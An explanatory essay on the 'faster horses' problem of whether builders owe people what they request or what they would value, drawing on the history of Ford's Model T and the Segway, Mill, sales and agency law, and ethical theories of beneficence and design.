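# Faster horses: do builders owe people what they ask for, or what they would value?

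## What is the faster-horses problem, and did it happen?

The faster-horses problem is the ethical question of whether people who make things for others owe them what they ask for or what they would value. The name comes from a remark that business writers attribute to Henry Ford, the American car manufacturer: "If I had asked people what they wanted, they would have said faster horses." Those who quote it usually mean that people tend to describe what they want as a better version of what they know. Someone who has only travelled by horse asks for a faster one, and a maker who takes the request literally breeds faster horses instead of building a car.

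The problem can arise for any *builder*, meaning anyone who designs or makes a tool, product or service for others to use, such as an architect or a software company. The *user* is the person it is for. The builder normally starts from a *request*, which is what the user asks for in their own words. A builder acting in good faith can do as the request says, or try to work out what the user would value and aim at that. Following the request may leave the user with exactly what they asked for but little use for it. Aiming at what the user would value may end in *paternalism*, where the builder substitutes their own judgement for the user's, for the user's good, in a matter that is the user's to decide.

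### From the request to the values behind it

Suppose that in about 1900, a traveller who lives some miles outside an American town and drives in by horse and buggy asks a builder for a faster horse. A user's *purpose* is what she wants the request to achieve, which in this case is reaching town sooner. A builder can often learn the purpose by asking one more question. The builder can then consider other ways to achieve it, such as a car, a lighter buggy, a better road, or an electric trolley line if enough people lived along the route to pay for it.

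The traveller may also have a *latent need*, meaning a need that she has but does not or cannot state. She needs transport that is cheap and reliable. She has probably never said so, because everyone she knows puts up with animals that tire, fall ill and eat on the days when they do no work. (Designers have methods for bringing such needs to light.)

Her *informed preference*, which is further from the request, is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. If she knew what a car would cost her, she might or might not prefer one. According to the historian James Flink's *The Car Culture*, tests of the period showed that a motorcar did about three times the work of a horse for the same running costs. Doctors, who drove their horses hard on calls, found it cheaper and more reliable, but the average family did not travel enough to save money by switching.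 So two travellers could make the same request for the same purpose and have different informed preferences. Philosophers also disagree about how much knowledge and reflection the definition should require.

Finally, there are the *values* that make these preferences matter: time at home, independence, safety, and perhaps her standing among the neighbours. Values can also support the request as it stands. Someone who keeps a trotter because she loves driving it is right to ask for a faster horse, and a car would serve her poorly.

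The builder hears only the request and must ask about or infer the rest, with more guesswork at each step away from what the user said. *Preference inference* means working out what someone wants from evidence other than a direct answer. A *stated preference* is what a person says they prefer, and a *revealed preference* is what their choices appear to show they prefer. The two can differ, as when a traveller says that safety matters most to her and then buys the fastest carriage in the county. Sometimes there is nothing yet to infer, because the person forms the preference while choosing or answering. This is called a *constructed preference*, and a farmer asked in 1895 to rank styles of motorcar would probably have formed one. In such a case, a builder can still hope for *endorsement*, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of a desire, a choice or something that someone else has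 done for them.

What the traveller would value is a hard factual question, and answering it does not settle the moral question of whether the builder owes her that. A horse breeder may be right that a customer would be happier with a car and still have no duty to start making cars. Perhaps the breeder owes her some advice, or just a sound horse. People who quote the Ford line as advice tend to answer the factual question and treat the moral one as answered too. Often they have profit in mind, which is a third question. If Ford grew rich by ignoring requests, that would show that ignoring them can be profitable, but not that Ford had owed anyone a car.

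### Where the saying comes from

Nobody has found the faster-horse line in anything Ford said or wrote. Garson O'Toole (2011), in *Quote attributed to Henry Ford about customers wanting a faster horse*, reported that the earliest attribution he could find dated from 2001, more than half a century after Ford's death. William Clay Ford Jr., a descendant, used the line in 2006 and accepted the attribution, but the attribution had already been circulating for at least five years.

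The image of the faster horse is older. O'Toole found it in a 1930 article in *The Quarterly Review of Biology* by Edward Menge, who complained that extending knowledge by one more step is not the same as developing science. Menge wrote that breeding ever faster homing pigeons did not yield the laws of telegraphy, "nor did breeding faster horses bring us the steam locomotive." He was criticizing unambitious research, and said nothing in the passage about asking customers what they want.

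The museum that holds Ford's papers has come to the same view of the attribution. In The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford's Quotations* (2013), Rebecca Bizonet, then an archivist there, wrote that researchers had never satisfactorily traced the line to Ford and that it begins to appear only in the early twenty-first century, quoted by business gurus. The museum's standard for authenticating a saying is not very strict, since its list, The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford Quotations* (2025), includes remarks from newspapers of his day and from books that others ghostwrote with his authority. Ford company staff may also have begun collecting his sayings as early as the mid-1920s, while he was still alive. The newspapers, ghostwriters and company staff are unlikely to have all missed a line this quotable.

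### What Ford did write about asking people

The closest thing to the faster-horses quote published under Ford's name is a passage in *My Life and Work*, a 1922 memoir that the journalist Samuel Crowther ghostwrote. *My Life and Work* says that if a hundred people are asked how they want a particular article made, about eighty will not know and will leave it to the maker, fifteen will think they must say something, and only five will have "preferences and reasons." It argues that the other ninety-five make up the real market for any product, and that a manufacturer should find out what will give them the best all-round service, make it well and sell it at the lowest possible price.

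This is a different point from the one in the saying. Ford asks how people want an article made, which assumes that they want it. He expects most of them not to know, whereas the people in the saying answer confidently and ask for the wrong thing. His description of the fifteen who speak because they feel they must is a fair early account of constructed preference. Ford and Crowther cite no survey, and the round numbers seem illustrative.

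The memoir also shows that Ford thought he was overruling a small minority of customers. In 1909, after a season of record sales, his salesmen pressed him to offer more models. He complained that they had "listened to the 5 per cent," meaning the few buyers with definite wishes, and had forgotten those who bought without fuss. Ford then announced that the company would build only the Model T, and that a customer could have it in any colour "so long as it is black." Yet on the same page he insists that a business must pay the closest attention to complaints and suggestions if it is to improve. He distinguished defects, which the company must investigate at once, from suggestions about style, which might be personal whims. He thought a salesman should respond to a whim by explaining that the existing car met all the customer's requirements, if that was true.

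Ford had grounds for thinking that this proviso held. He designed eight models before the Model T and sold them over five years, and he wrote in his memoir that the public "had given its reactions" to them. Almost every feature of the Model T had appeared in an earlier car. So Ford did consult people, by selling them cars and watching what sold and what broke.

### Buyers who already wanted a car

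The saying also misrepresents the public by implying that people could not imagine a car before the Model T. Cain's *Motor vehicle registrations, by vehicle type* gives 8,000 registered automobiles in the United States in 1900 and 194,400 in 1908, so the number had grown about twenty-four times over by the year the Model T went on sale.

What people said at the time also supports this. Flink writes that by 1903, when Ford founded his company, many Americans already expected the automobile to replace the horse before long, and that so many newspapers and magazines had written about a car for everyone that Ford could have picked up the idea by reading them. In 1900, Albert Pope, then the country's leading maker of bicycles and automobiles, announced that his 15,000 bicycle agents were "fairly howling" for cars. Flink also quotes a 1903 complaint in the trade journal *Motor Age* about the man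 who asks for a cheap car. He wants to pay about $400, the price of a good horse and buggy, for an automobile that goes four to six times as fast as the horse, and two or three times as far at the same expense.

Most families didn't have a horse to improve on, either. Flink cites a carriage maker's estimate that about 125 families in Muncie, Indiana, owned a horse and buggy in 1890, nearly all of them in business. By about 1906, the city and its county had some 200 cars.

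Much of this evidence comes from manufacturers and the motor press, who had good reason to exaggerate demand, and registrations count only people who could afford a car. According to Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2025), in *The Model T*, the car in 1909 was a luxury that the rich owned mostly for leisure or status, and in 1910 the United States still had fewer than 50 passenger cars for every 10,000 people. The car became a mass-market good only over the next ten years. From state and county records, they conclude that the Model T drew in new buyers, many of them rural, and did not simply take sales from other makes. The early figures therefore cannot show what the other 99 per cent would have asked for, and some of them might well have asked for horses.

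But both accounts agree that price held people back. Flink holds that only the high price of cars kept mass motoring from moving beyond sentiment until after 1910, and that manufacturers, who could sell every expensive car they made, rejected the idea of making cheaper ones. Eli and colleagues find that the Model T sold less well abroad because it cost roughly 20 to 150 per cent more there, not because foreigners disliked it. If the obstacle had been a failure of imagination, cutting the price would have done little to remove it.

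Ford's own sales, as the memoir reports them, show what price could do, though less neatly than he believed:

| Year | Cars on offer | Cars sold |
|---|---|---|
| First year (from 1903) | One model, from $850 | 1,708 |
| Second year | Three models, up to $2,000 | 1,695 |
| 1905–06 | Two models, $1,000 and $2,000 | 1,599 |
| 1906–07 | Three small models, $600 to $750 | 8,423 |
| 1907–08 | Small models and a large six-cylinder car | 6,398 |
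| 1908–09 | Model T (touring car $850) and two older models | 10,607 |
| 1909–10 | Model T only (touring car $950) | 18,664 |
| 1910–11 | Model T only (touring car $780) | 34,528 |

When sales slipped to 1,599 cars, some people blamed the lack of new models. Ford blamed the price, cut it, and sold more than five times as many cars the next year. He called this "the complete demonstration of what price meant," but the company had also switched from touring cars to small runabouts and moved into a bigger factory. Because the trade could not keep up with its orders, the bigger factory would have raised sales by itself. Three years later Ford raised the price of the touring car by $100, and sales went up by three quarters. Still, a great many people wanted a car, and some of them said so, but they lacked one they could afford.

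When Ford announced a car cheap enough for any man on a good salary to own, the general prediction was that he would be out of business in six months, because people in the trade thought that nobody could build a good car at a low price and that only the wealthy would buy one anyway. Ford understood manufacturing costs and the size of the market better than these experts did, but he agreed with the man in *Motor Age* about what ordinary travellers wanted.

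### Ford against General Motors

The later history of the Model T is awkward for anyone who tells the story as a lesson in ignoring customers. In 1921 Ford held 59 per cent of the market and General Motors 15 per cent, according to the bookseller Powell's summary of Kuhn's history *GM Passes Ford*. (Bill of Rights Institute's *Henry Ford and Alfred P. Sloan* puts the General Motors share at under 13 per cent.) General Motors sold a range of makes, from the cheap Chevrolet up to the Cadillac. Henry Ford kept selling the Model T until 1927, when its share had fallen so far that he had to shut down production. Clarke, in *Trust and power*, calls this a painful lesson that a low price did not sustain the brand's sales. A new model did not restore the company's old dominance. Its share was about 42 per cent in 1930 and below 20 per cent in 1941, by which time General Motors had long since overtaken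 it, according to the company's own report for 1947, cited by Hounshell (1999) in *Assets, Organizations, Strategies, and Traditions*.

A *Harvard Business Review* article, quoted in Elezea's *Apple and Faster Horses* (2011), blames Ford's ruin on "his refusal to continuously test his vision against reality." I think the record supports this explanation better than the natural but cruder reading of these figures, that Ford suffered because he stopped listening.

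In 1909 Ford had also overruled customers who asked for variety, and he prospered. But he had sold eight models over the previous five years, whereas by the mid-1920s he had kept to one basic design for most of two decades. The buyers had changed too. According to Flink, the new-car market was approaching saturation in the early 1920s, and people who already own a car are likely to look for different things in their next one than first-time buyers do.

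Kuhn complicates the case by crediting General Motors' victory to its management system under Alfred Sloan, which is different from attention to customers. Ford despised the yearly model change, which in his view offered "something new, not something better," and he wanted to build a car so durable that nobody would ever need to buy a second. This was not a stupid view of what was good for his customers, but their purchases went against it. Market shares can't show whether they would have endorsed that choice on reflection, with the running costs in front of them.

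### The Segway

In December 2001 the inventor Dean Kamen unveiled the Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that balances itself while the rider stands on it. According to the radio station KMUW, he said at the launch that the Segway would do for city dwellers what Henry Ford had done for rural America. He told Time magazine that it "will be to the car what the car was to the horse and buggy." John Doerr, one of his main backers, predicted that the company would reach a billion dollars in sales faster than any before it. The company planned for its new factory to be able to make 40,000 machines a month by the end of 2002.

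Segway had planned to sell as many as 100,000 scooters in the first thirteen months, according to a Fast Company article republished as IPS News' *Segway, the most hyped invention since the Macintosh, ends production*. In September 2006, nearly five years after the launch, the company recalled about 23,500 Segways, according to CPSC's *Segway Inc. Announces Recall to Repair Segway Personal Transporters* (2006). CBS News' *Segway Recalls All Scooters* reported that these were all the Segways it had shipped, and they were fewer than it had planned to make in a single month. Production ended in 2020 after total sales of about 140,000, mostly for uses such as guided tours and security patrols.

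Morris (2020), in *The Segway rolls into the sunset*, gives several reasons the Segway failed. It cost $5,000, as much as a decent used car, many riders found it intimidating, and it came to look slightly ridiculous. But Morris points out that by 2020 cities all over the world had filled with rental bicycles and electric scooters, which people used for the kind of short urban trip Kamen had in mind. Kamen seems to have been right about the latent need but wrong about the product that would meet it, and a builder who looks past what people ask for has to get both right.

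Few members of the public had a chance to correct Kamen. Before news of the project leaked in January 2001, he showed the Segway only when he had to or to luminaries such as Steve Jobs, and he became even more selective after the leak. One of those luminaries, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, wondered aloud whether there was any distance, too long to walk and too short to drive, at which people would prefer a Segway to everything else. But Kamen said, "There's no question in my mind that we have the right answer." Ford and Crowther wrote of the Model T, with hindsight, that there had been "no guessing" about its success. Such confidence evidently does not show whether a builder has read users correctly.

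This is why the Ford story, even in a corrected form, proves so little about whether builders should look past requests. People retell it because the car succeeded. If the Segway had succeeded too, they might now be quoting Kamen's line about the horse and buggy as well. To judge the practice, we would need to know how often builders who overrode requests turned out to be right, and how builders who did as their customers asked fared in comparison. One success and one flop are not enough to show that. The two cases do suggest that Ford's advantage was finding out early and cheaply when he was wrong. One of his own flops, a fifty-horsepower car meant to "burn up the roads," helped to cut his sales in 1907–08, and he dropped it.

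### People who never bought a car

The car also affected many people who did not use it. Flink reports that early motorists in the countryside endangered livestock and horse-drawn traffic, and that their cars raised dust that damaged crops and settled on farmhouses. Farmers were angriest between 1904 and 1906, though they objected more to speeding and reckless driving than to the car. Many soon bought cars of their own, but those who didn't were still exposed to the dust and danger and got nothing in exchange.

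The larger drawbacks came later, and Flink stresses that nobody foresaw them. Cars, fuel, roads, insurance and accidents would eventually cost more per head than any conceivable system of trolleys and railways, and exhaust would become a more dangerous pollutant than horse manure. This is also a problem for the idea of an informed preference. The traveller of 1900 would have wanted a car "if she knew what it would cost," but neither she nor any builder could have known, and some of the drawbacks depended on how many other people chose cars.

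Horses harmed bystanders too. At the turn of the century they left an estimated 2.5 million pounds of manure on the streets of New York every day, and the city removed about 15,000 dead horses a year. Flink judges the car culture a vast improvement on the horses and rails it replaced. He may be right, but that judgement weighs everyone's gains and losses. A builder cannot reach it by studying the traveller alone, because her informed preference takes account of the farmer beside the road only as far as she cares about him.

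## Does doing what someone asks already mean looking past their words?

Even someone who thinks builders owe people only what they ask for has to decide what counts as giving them that. In the last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that an onlooker knows to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill wrote that the onlooker may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man "does not desire to fall into the river."

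Mill limited this permission to cases where someone has established that the bridge is unsafe, there is no time to warn the man, and the harm is certain. If crossing is merely risky, Mill thought others should only warn him, because only he can judge whether his reasons justify the risk. Mill made exceptions for children, the delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think. He also supposed only that the man is wrong about the bridge, not about whether his errand is worth the walk.

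The remark about desire isn't enough to support the argument. A man who hears the warning and disbelieves it doesn't desire to fall into the river either, so the remark alone would let the onlooker drag him back too. Mill rules this out by allowing force only when there is no time to warn. A builder taking a request almost always has time to speak, so Mill's case gives builders very little licence to override anyone. It is more useful as an account of what the man is doing. He steps onto the bridge to reach the other side, and someone who waved him on, knowing it would collapse, would not be helping him do what he wanted.

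Mill then applied similar reasoning to the sale of poisons. He thought the state may require a warning label because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the drug is poisonous. But he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because it would always add expense and would sometimes make it impossible to buy the drug for a legitimate use. Unlike a label, a certificate requirement moves the decision from the buyer to the doctor.

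### Goods for a particular purpose

American sales law has a more exact version of the idea. Section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that US states have adopted, creates an "implied warranty of fitness for a particular purpose". This is a guarantee that the goods will suit the buyer's use, even if the seller never said so. It applies if, when the parties make the contract, the seller has reason to know the buyer's particular purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose or supply suitable goods.

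According to the comments, the buyer must rely on the seller, but need not state the purpose if the circumstances make it apparent. A particular purpose is a use beyond the ordinary one. People generally use shoes for walking on ordinary ground, for example, but a seller may know that a customer has chosen a pair for climbing mountains. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-315* has the same statutory wording, and the United Nations convention on international sales has a similar rule.

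A dealer who gives honest advice can still be liable under this warranty if the product is wrong for the job. In June 1964 Michael Catania asked a Connecticut paint dealer to recommend something for the outside stucco walls of his house, and told him that the stucco was chalky and powdery. The dealer sold him a paint made for shingles and advised him to wire-brush any loose particles first. Catania followed the instructions, but by November the paint was peeling, because stucco in that condition needed sandblasting. In *Catania v. Brown*, the appeal judge, Jacobs (1967), upheld the decision against the dealer and noted that this warranty does not rest on negligence, fraud or lack of good faith.

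Courts have not always looked so far past the order. Chest of Books' *Warranty Part 12* recounts an older English case in which a buyer ordered a patented "smoke-consuming furnace" by name for his brewing copper. The furnace proved useless for brewing, and he returned it. The court made him pay the full £15 15s. because the seller had supplied the machine he specified, even though the order mentioned the brewing copper and the seller almost certainly knew its purpose. Under the modern Code, naming a product is only one piece of evidence about whether the buyer relied on the seller. A buyer who names a product because the seller recommended it for the job may well be relying on the seller, unlike one who insists on a brand.

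Brain (2020), in *The Unnecessary Implied Warranty of Fitness for a Particular Purpose*, argues that this warranty adds nothing to what the buyer and seller said. Brain imagines a diver shopping for a watch. In one version, the shop owner volunteers that a certain watch stays watertight down to 200 feet, and she buys it. In the other, she says she needs a watch that does this, and the owner recommends the same one. Lawyers class the first as an express warranty and the second as an implied one. Brain calls this distinction nonsense because the owner has promised the same thing both times.

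Brain finds the same pattern in *Jones v. Bright* (1829), the English case that lawyers usually credit with creating the warranty. A shipowner needed copper to sheathe the hull of the *Isabella*. A mutual acquaintance told the sellers this, and one of them replied, "Your friend may depend on it, we will supply him well." Such copper usually lasted four or five years, but this lot lasted four months. The sellers blamed barnacles in the river at Sierra Leone, but the jury found the copper at fault. Three of the four appeal judges treated the seller's reply as an express warranty.

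If Brain is right, a seller who hears the buyer's purpose and then supplies a product has in effect promised that it will serve that purpose. Paying attention to the purpose is then part of understanding the exchange, not an extra kindness. This matters in practice because a seller can exclude the implied warranty with a conspicuous written notice but can't cancel an express promise with a disclaimer.

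### Instructions and contracts

A shopkeeper and a customer each look after their own interests, but a legal agent agrees to act on behalf of another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes US agency law in a Restatement, which courts often follow although it is not a statute. Under its *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, based on what the principal has communicated.

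Open Casebook's *Agency* reproduces the section on how to interpret those wishes. An agent may do what the principal states or implies, along with whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. If the agent knows that the principal uses a word in an unusual sense, the agent should follow that sense. Otherwise the agent should interpret both the instruction and the principal's objectives as a reasonable person would in the circumstances. An agent told to drive a package across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but not a games console. An agent told to repair the brakes does not need permission to use a particular socket, but would need it to open a laboratory to develop better brakes.

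This latitude can also work against the person who gives the instruction. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which the court held that homeowners were bound by contract terms printed on the wrapping of shingles their roofers had ordered and opened. Agents also owe their principals a fiduciary duty, which is a special duty of loyalty, but they must comply with all lawful instructions rather than improve on them.

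Most builders are not agents, but many have contracts with their users. Section 205 of the Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* places a duty of good faith and fair dealing on both parties to every contract. The official comment describes good faith as "faithfulness to an agreed common purpose" and consistency with the other party's "justified expectations".

Feinman, in *Good Faith and Reasonable Expectations* (2014), traces a long dispute about what "good faith" means. Robert Summers, whose analysis the Restatement adopted, thought that the term had no general meaning and served to exclude various kinds of bad faith. Steven Burton thought that a party acts in bad faith by trying to take back opportunities it gave up in making the contract. The judge Richard Posner took a view similar to Burton's. In *Market Street Associates Limited Partnership v. Frey* (1991), he described the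 duty as an attempt to approximate the terms the parties would have negotiated if they had foreseen their dispute, and denied that it was "some newfangled bit of welfare-state paternalism". Although Posner wanted no altruism in contract law, his test still requires a judge to ask what the deal was for.

Feinman discusses a New Jersey case in which a racquet club could exercise an option in its lease by giving notice and making a payment. The club gave notice but did not pay, largely because the landlord and its lawyer sent evasive replies designed to defeat the option. The state's supreme court found a breach of good faith even though the landlord had kept to every express term. Other courts are stricter about the text. When Burger King authorized a competing restaurant in the same Montana city as one of its franchisees, a federal appeals court rejected the franchisee's claim because he could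 not point to an express term that the company had broken. The duty of good faith also begins only once there is a contract, and the contracts scholar Farnsworth notes that American common law imposes no such duty during negotiations.

### The boat paint

Suppose a customer asks a shopkeeper for a certain exterior paint by name and mentions that it is for the hull of her boat. The shopkeeper knows the paint will peel off within weeks. If he sells it to her without saying so, he has given her exactly what she asked for but has still let her down, and it is hard to explain how without mentioning what she wanted the paint for.

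The warranty of fitness may not help her. The shopkeeper knows the purpose, but she chose the paint herself, so it is doubtful whether she relied on his judgment. If she had asked whether it would do and he had nodded, he would be in the same position as Catania's dealer. If he only kept quiet, a court might decide from the circumstances that she was not relying on him. Yet the silent shopkeeper has behaved worse than a dealer who makes an honest mistake. The warranty is an imperfect guide to good faith because it settles who bears the loss when goods turn out to be unsuitable. The shopkeeper's silence is wrong because he takes her money knowing that she is mistaken about what she is buying, when he could correct her in one sentence.

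Now suppose she sends an employee to buy the paint, and the shopkeeper warns him about it. She wants a painted hull, so he should not just buy the tins and say nothing. He may buy marine paint instead if he can reasonably believe she would want that, for example because he knows she uses that brand name for any hull paint. Otherwise he should ring her, because she may have a reason for her choice that he has not thought of.

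The contractual duty of good faith applies after the sale. Say she has paid for a suitable marine paint, and the contract allows the shop to send an "equivalent" if it runs out. The shop sends a paint that matches in colour and price but comes off in water. The shop can point to the contract's wording, but it has abandoned the common purpose, and on Posner's test she would never have agreed to a term that allowed this. Miller Law quotes a formula that fits the case well: a party may not use a discretion under the contract to "evade the spirit of the transaction".

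Each of these duties depends on the facts. If she never mentions the boat, the shopkeeper owes her only paint that is good for its ordinary uses. LexPlug's *Bayliner Marine Corp. v. Crow* summarizes a 1999 Virginia decision as requiring the buyer to have communicated the particular need. The official comments to the Code give her slightly more protection, since a shopkeeper who can see her half-sanded boat through the window may have reason to know what the paint is for. Likewise, an employee who doesn't know about the boat may just buy the tins, and a substitute that works on house walls is a fair equivalent for a house paint. None of these rules requires anyone to ask about the paint's purpose. Mill did suggest that sellers of poison might have to ask the buyer's purpose and write down the answer, but his aim was to catch poisoners.

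Suppose instead that she mentions the hull but is a boatbuilder with her own specification, and wants no advice. She is not relying on the shopkeeper, so there is no warranty of fitness. Her employee should assume that she means the paint she named, and the shop should judge any substitute by her specification. But a shopkeeper who knows that the paint will peel should still say so, because she has declined only to let him choose, not to hear facts about the paint. Mill went too far in writing that a buyer *cannot* wish not to know. The agency Restatement recognizes that principals may consent to otherwise disloyal conduct while making clear that they do not want certain facts. A boatbuilder could also refuse the information, but the shopkeeper should not assume that she would.

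Finally, he may warn her and find that she wants the paint anyway, perhaps because the boat only has to look blue for a photograph on Saturday. In that case there is no warranty, and the employee must buy what she asked for. A shop that secretly gave her marine paint instead would be breaking its contract, even if the hull still looked good a year later. She is no longer like the man on the bridge, because she now knows what will happen, and it is up to her to judge whether her reason is good enough.

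### Whose purpose counts

In all of these rules, the purpose comes from the user or from both parties together. The seller is held to the use the buyer has in mind, the agent to the principal's objectives, and the parties to a contract to what they agreed. The source of the purpose matters because most purposes serve further ones. The customer wants paint to protect the hull, she wants a sound hull so that she can sail, and she may sail mainly to spend time away from her relatives. A shopkeeper might think of a cheaper way for her to do that, but she came in about the hull, and he has no authority to replace her purpose with a further one, even if it matters more to her.

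Mill's defence of leaving people alone supports stopping there. He wrote that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what they choose is desirable, or at least endurable, to them. That evidence is weak when the person has a relevant fact wrong, as the man on the bridge does, but not merely because someone else would have chosen differently.

Under these rules, if the traveller has told the horse breeder she wants a faster horse to reach town sooner, he should not sell her one that he knows will go lame on a hard road. If he knows the road is too rutted for any horse to beat her present one, he should tell her before he takes her money. The rules do not require him to work out whether she would be happier with a car, and they do not permit him to deliver one instead of the horse.

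## Why might a builder owe more than the request and its purpose?

It is tempting to think that the horse breeder should do more than sell the traveller a sound horse and warn her about the road. He knows his trade better than she does, she is relying on him, and she will be the one who drives whatever she buys. Set out in steps, the argument for a wider duty runs as follows:

1. Users can ask only for what they can imagine.
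2. The builder knows more than they do about what is possible.
3. Users rely on the builder and must live with the result.
4. So a builder who acts in good faith must try to find out what they would value.

### Testing the argument

As it stands, the claim about imagination is false. A traveller who asks for any way to reach town in half the time has made a request that a car would satisfy, even if she can't imagine one. And some users imagine more than builders do. *Protect and Appreciate* (Keinonen 2010), an article on the ethics of design, discusses what the innovation researcher Eric von Hippel calls lead users, people who have a need before the rest of the market does and who would gain so much from a solution that they may invent one themselves. The man in *Motor Age* invented nothing, but he described a cheap car that manufacturers did not want to build. A weaker claim is still true: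 many users ask for less than they could have, because nobody has told them that something better exists or that they could afford it.

Builders usually know more than users about what is possible, but mostly within their own trade. A horse breeder in 1900 could spot a lame horse but might know less about cars than a customer who read the newspapers. He also knew less than she did about her daily life, her money and her reasons for going to town. Keinonen describes some designers who act like doctors, hearing about users' problems as a doctor hears about symptoms, and others who act like students and go to watch users at work. Since each side knows things the other doesn't, the builder's expertise is a better reason for them to talk than for the builder to decide.

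If people's reliance on a builder creates a duty to them, architects should have a stronger duty than paint shops, because people rely on them more. A family may spend forty years in a house whose architect put the only bathroom up a steep flight of stairs, whereas someone who dislikes a paint can buy another tin.

Even where all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are claims of fact and a duty also needs a moral principle. The premises also fit a more modest conclusion. If the traveller's problem is that she doesn't know about cars, the breeder could just tell her about them, without finding out what she would value. But a full list of the vehicles on sale in 1900 would help her very little, and to pick out the two or three facts that matter to her, he has to learn something about how she lives. Informing people well therefore takes some inquiry,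 though much less than a study of their values.

The conclusion also leaves open what the builder must do. He might have a duty to *inquire*, which means making a reasonable effort to learn what the user would value. A duty to *offer* would require him to tell her about something that might suit her better, or make it available, and let her choose. A duty to *deliver* would require him to supply it. The breeder inquires if he asks how often she goes to town and why, offers if he mentions that the local doctor is pleased with his motorcar, and delivers if he supplies a car. Builders can do one of these without the others. Kamen, for example, built a vehicle for city dwellers after showing it to very few of them.

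### People who depend on the builder

A principle from the political philosopher Robert Goodin could explain why a builder owes more than the request and its purpose. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin argued that we have obligations to many people who are vulnerable to our choices, although people often suppose that they owe special care only to those to whom they have made a commitment, such as a promise or a contract. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a commentary on the book, his principle is that we acquire special responsibilities to protect other people's interests to the extent that those interests depend on our choices or are specially vulnerable to them.

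*Professional Responsibilities*, from the same commentary, describes how Goodin traced the duties of professionals such as doctors, lawyers and teachers to their clients' vulnerability. Those duties often include doing the client good as well as avoiding harm. An architect's client is similarly vulnerable, because she can't check the load on a beam and a mistake could ruin her.

Whether the traveller is vulnerable in this way depends on the definition. Schroeder and Gefenas discuss one from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, which describes vulnerable people as "substantially incapable of protecting" their own interests. They argue that a good definition must also mention an outside danger. A traveller who can question the breeder, ask her neighbours and buy elsewhere is not vulnerable by that standard, though she may be when she uses a lift.

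Goodin's own wording is looser, since it covers anyone who depends on another person's choices. But it gives the breeder only a responsibility to *protect* her interests. He would fail in that if he sold her a horse that bolts. It is much less clear that she needs protection from owning a good horse when a car would have served her better. So Goodin's principle gives builders a strong reason to find out how their products might hurt people and to offer warnings and safer alternatives, but a weaker reason to look for improvements nobody has asked for.

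### Happiness as the user sees it

The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant went beyond protection and held that everyone has a duty of beneficence, which means promoting the happiness of others in need, as far as one's means allow, without hoping for anything in return. Baron and Fahmy argue in *Beneficence and Other Duties of Love in The Metaphysics of Morals* that "in need" covers more than distress. Because Kant also describes the duty as making other people's ends one's own, they take it to include help with personal projects. On that reading, helping someone get to town sooner would count as beneficence.

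Kant wrote that, except with young children and the insane, I can benefit someone "only in accordance with his concepts of happiness". His example of getting this wrong is forcing a gift on a person. This condition gives a builder a reason to ask what the traveller values, because the builder can't assume that they share the same idea of a good life. It is also a reason not to deliver a car merely because the builder thinks speed is what matters.

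A builder need not make everything a customer wants. Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that other people decide what belongs to their happiness, but that I may refuse them things I do not think belong to it, unless they have a right to demand them. A carriage maker who considers racing carriages a folly may therefore turn down an order for one. But he must not accept the order and then build a sensible family carriage instead, even if he considers that a kindness.

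Kant's duty does not fit most builders well, though, because they sell what they make. He dealt with sales under the heading of right, which he said concerns whether each person's free choice is compatible with the other's, not whether someone who buys goods for his business profits from them. On this view, a breeder who honestly supplies the horse has done the traveller no wrong, even if a car would have made her happier. He has a duty of beneficence, as everyone does, but being his customer gives her no special claim to it. Kant's argument applies more directly to people who give their work away, such as an engineer who designs a well for a village. Kant said that a giver should also avoid appearing to want to put the recipient under an obligation, which humbles people in their own eyes.

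### Protection and appreciation

Keinonen asked a similar question about user-centred design, in which designers base their work on information about the people who will use the product. Its practitioners say they serve users' needs, and he wanted to know whether this justifies what they do.

Following the philosopher Garrett Thomson, Keinonen separates three things that people call needs. Some are desires, as when a family feels it must have a bigger apartment. Some are means to a goal, as when a family in a two-bedroom apartment needs a third bedroom so that the parents and each of two daughters can have their own. Others are *fundamental needs*, such as privacy and shelter, and going without them harms people seriously enough to justify a claim on others. Keinonen holds that only fundamental needs create moral responsibilities for designers.

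He draws two standards from the philosophical writing on such needs. *Protection* means choosing designs that reduce harm to users and avoid causing new harm, ahead of aims such as pleasure or profit. *Appreciation* means treating users as people who can act and decide for themselves, and not as components of a system. Designers can do well on one and badly on the other, and Keinonen illustrates the four combinations with imaginary makers of a music player:

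| | Little protection | Strong protection |
|---|---|---|
| **Little appreciation** | *Exploit*: release a player full of bugs to learn what people want | *Cushion*: lock the player to one system and load it with popular western music |
| **Strong appreciation** | *Excite*: open it to every source, supply tools for modifying it, and leave users with the risks | *Nurture*: guide users to music through their past choices and other listeners' recommendations |

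This account supports a duty to inquire more firmly than Kant's does. Designers can't meet a need they don't know about, and Keinonen thinks that people are not the only judges of their own fundamental needs. Experts must assess those needs, or work them out in dialogue with the people who have them. He is more cautious about what designers must do next, noting that responsibility for other people's needs often extends only to giving them a fair opportunity to meet those needs themselves. Since products also seldom satisfy needs directly, but enable people to satisfy them, this responsibility is close to a duty to offer.

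But a latent need may not be a fundamental one. Someone may have a latent need for a lighter suitcase, but nobody would call its absence a serious harm. According to Keinonen, companies in mature markets turned to features that delight users because every competitor already supplied the features users would miss. People quote the Ford line to praise products that delight, but Keinonen's argument for a duty is weakest for those products and applies much better to essentials such as brakes.

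### Builders as fiduciaries

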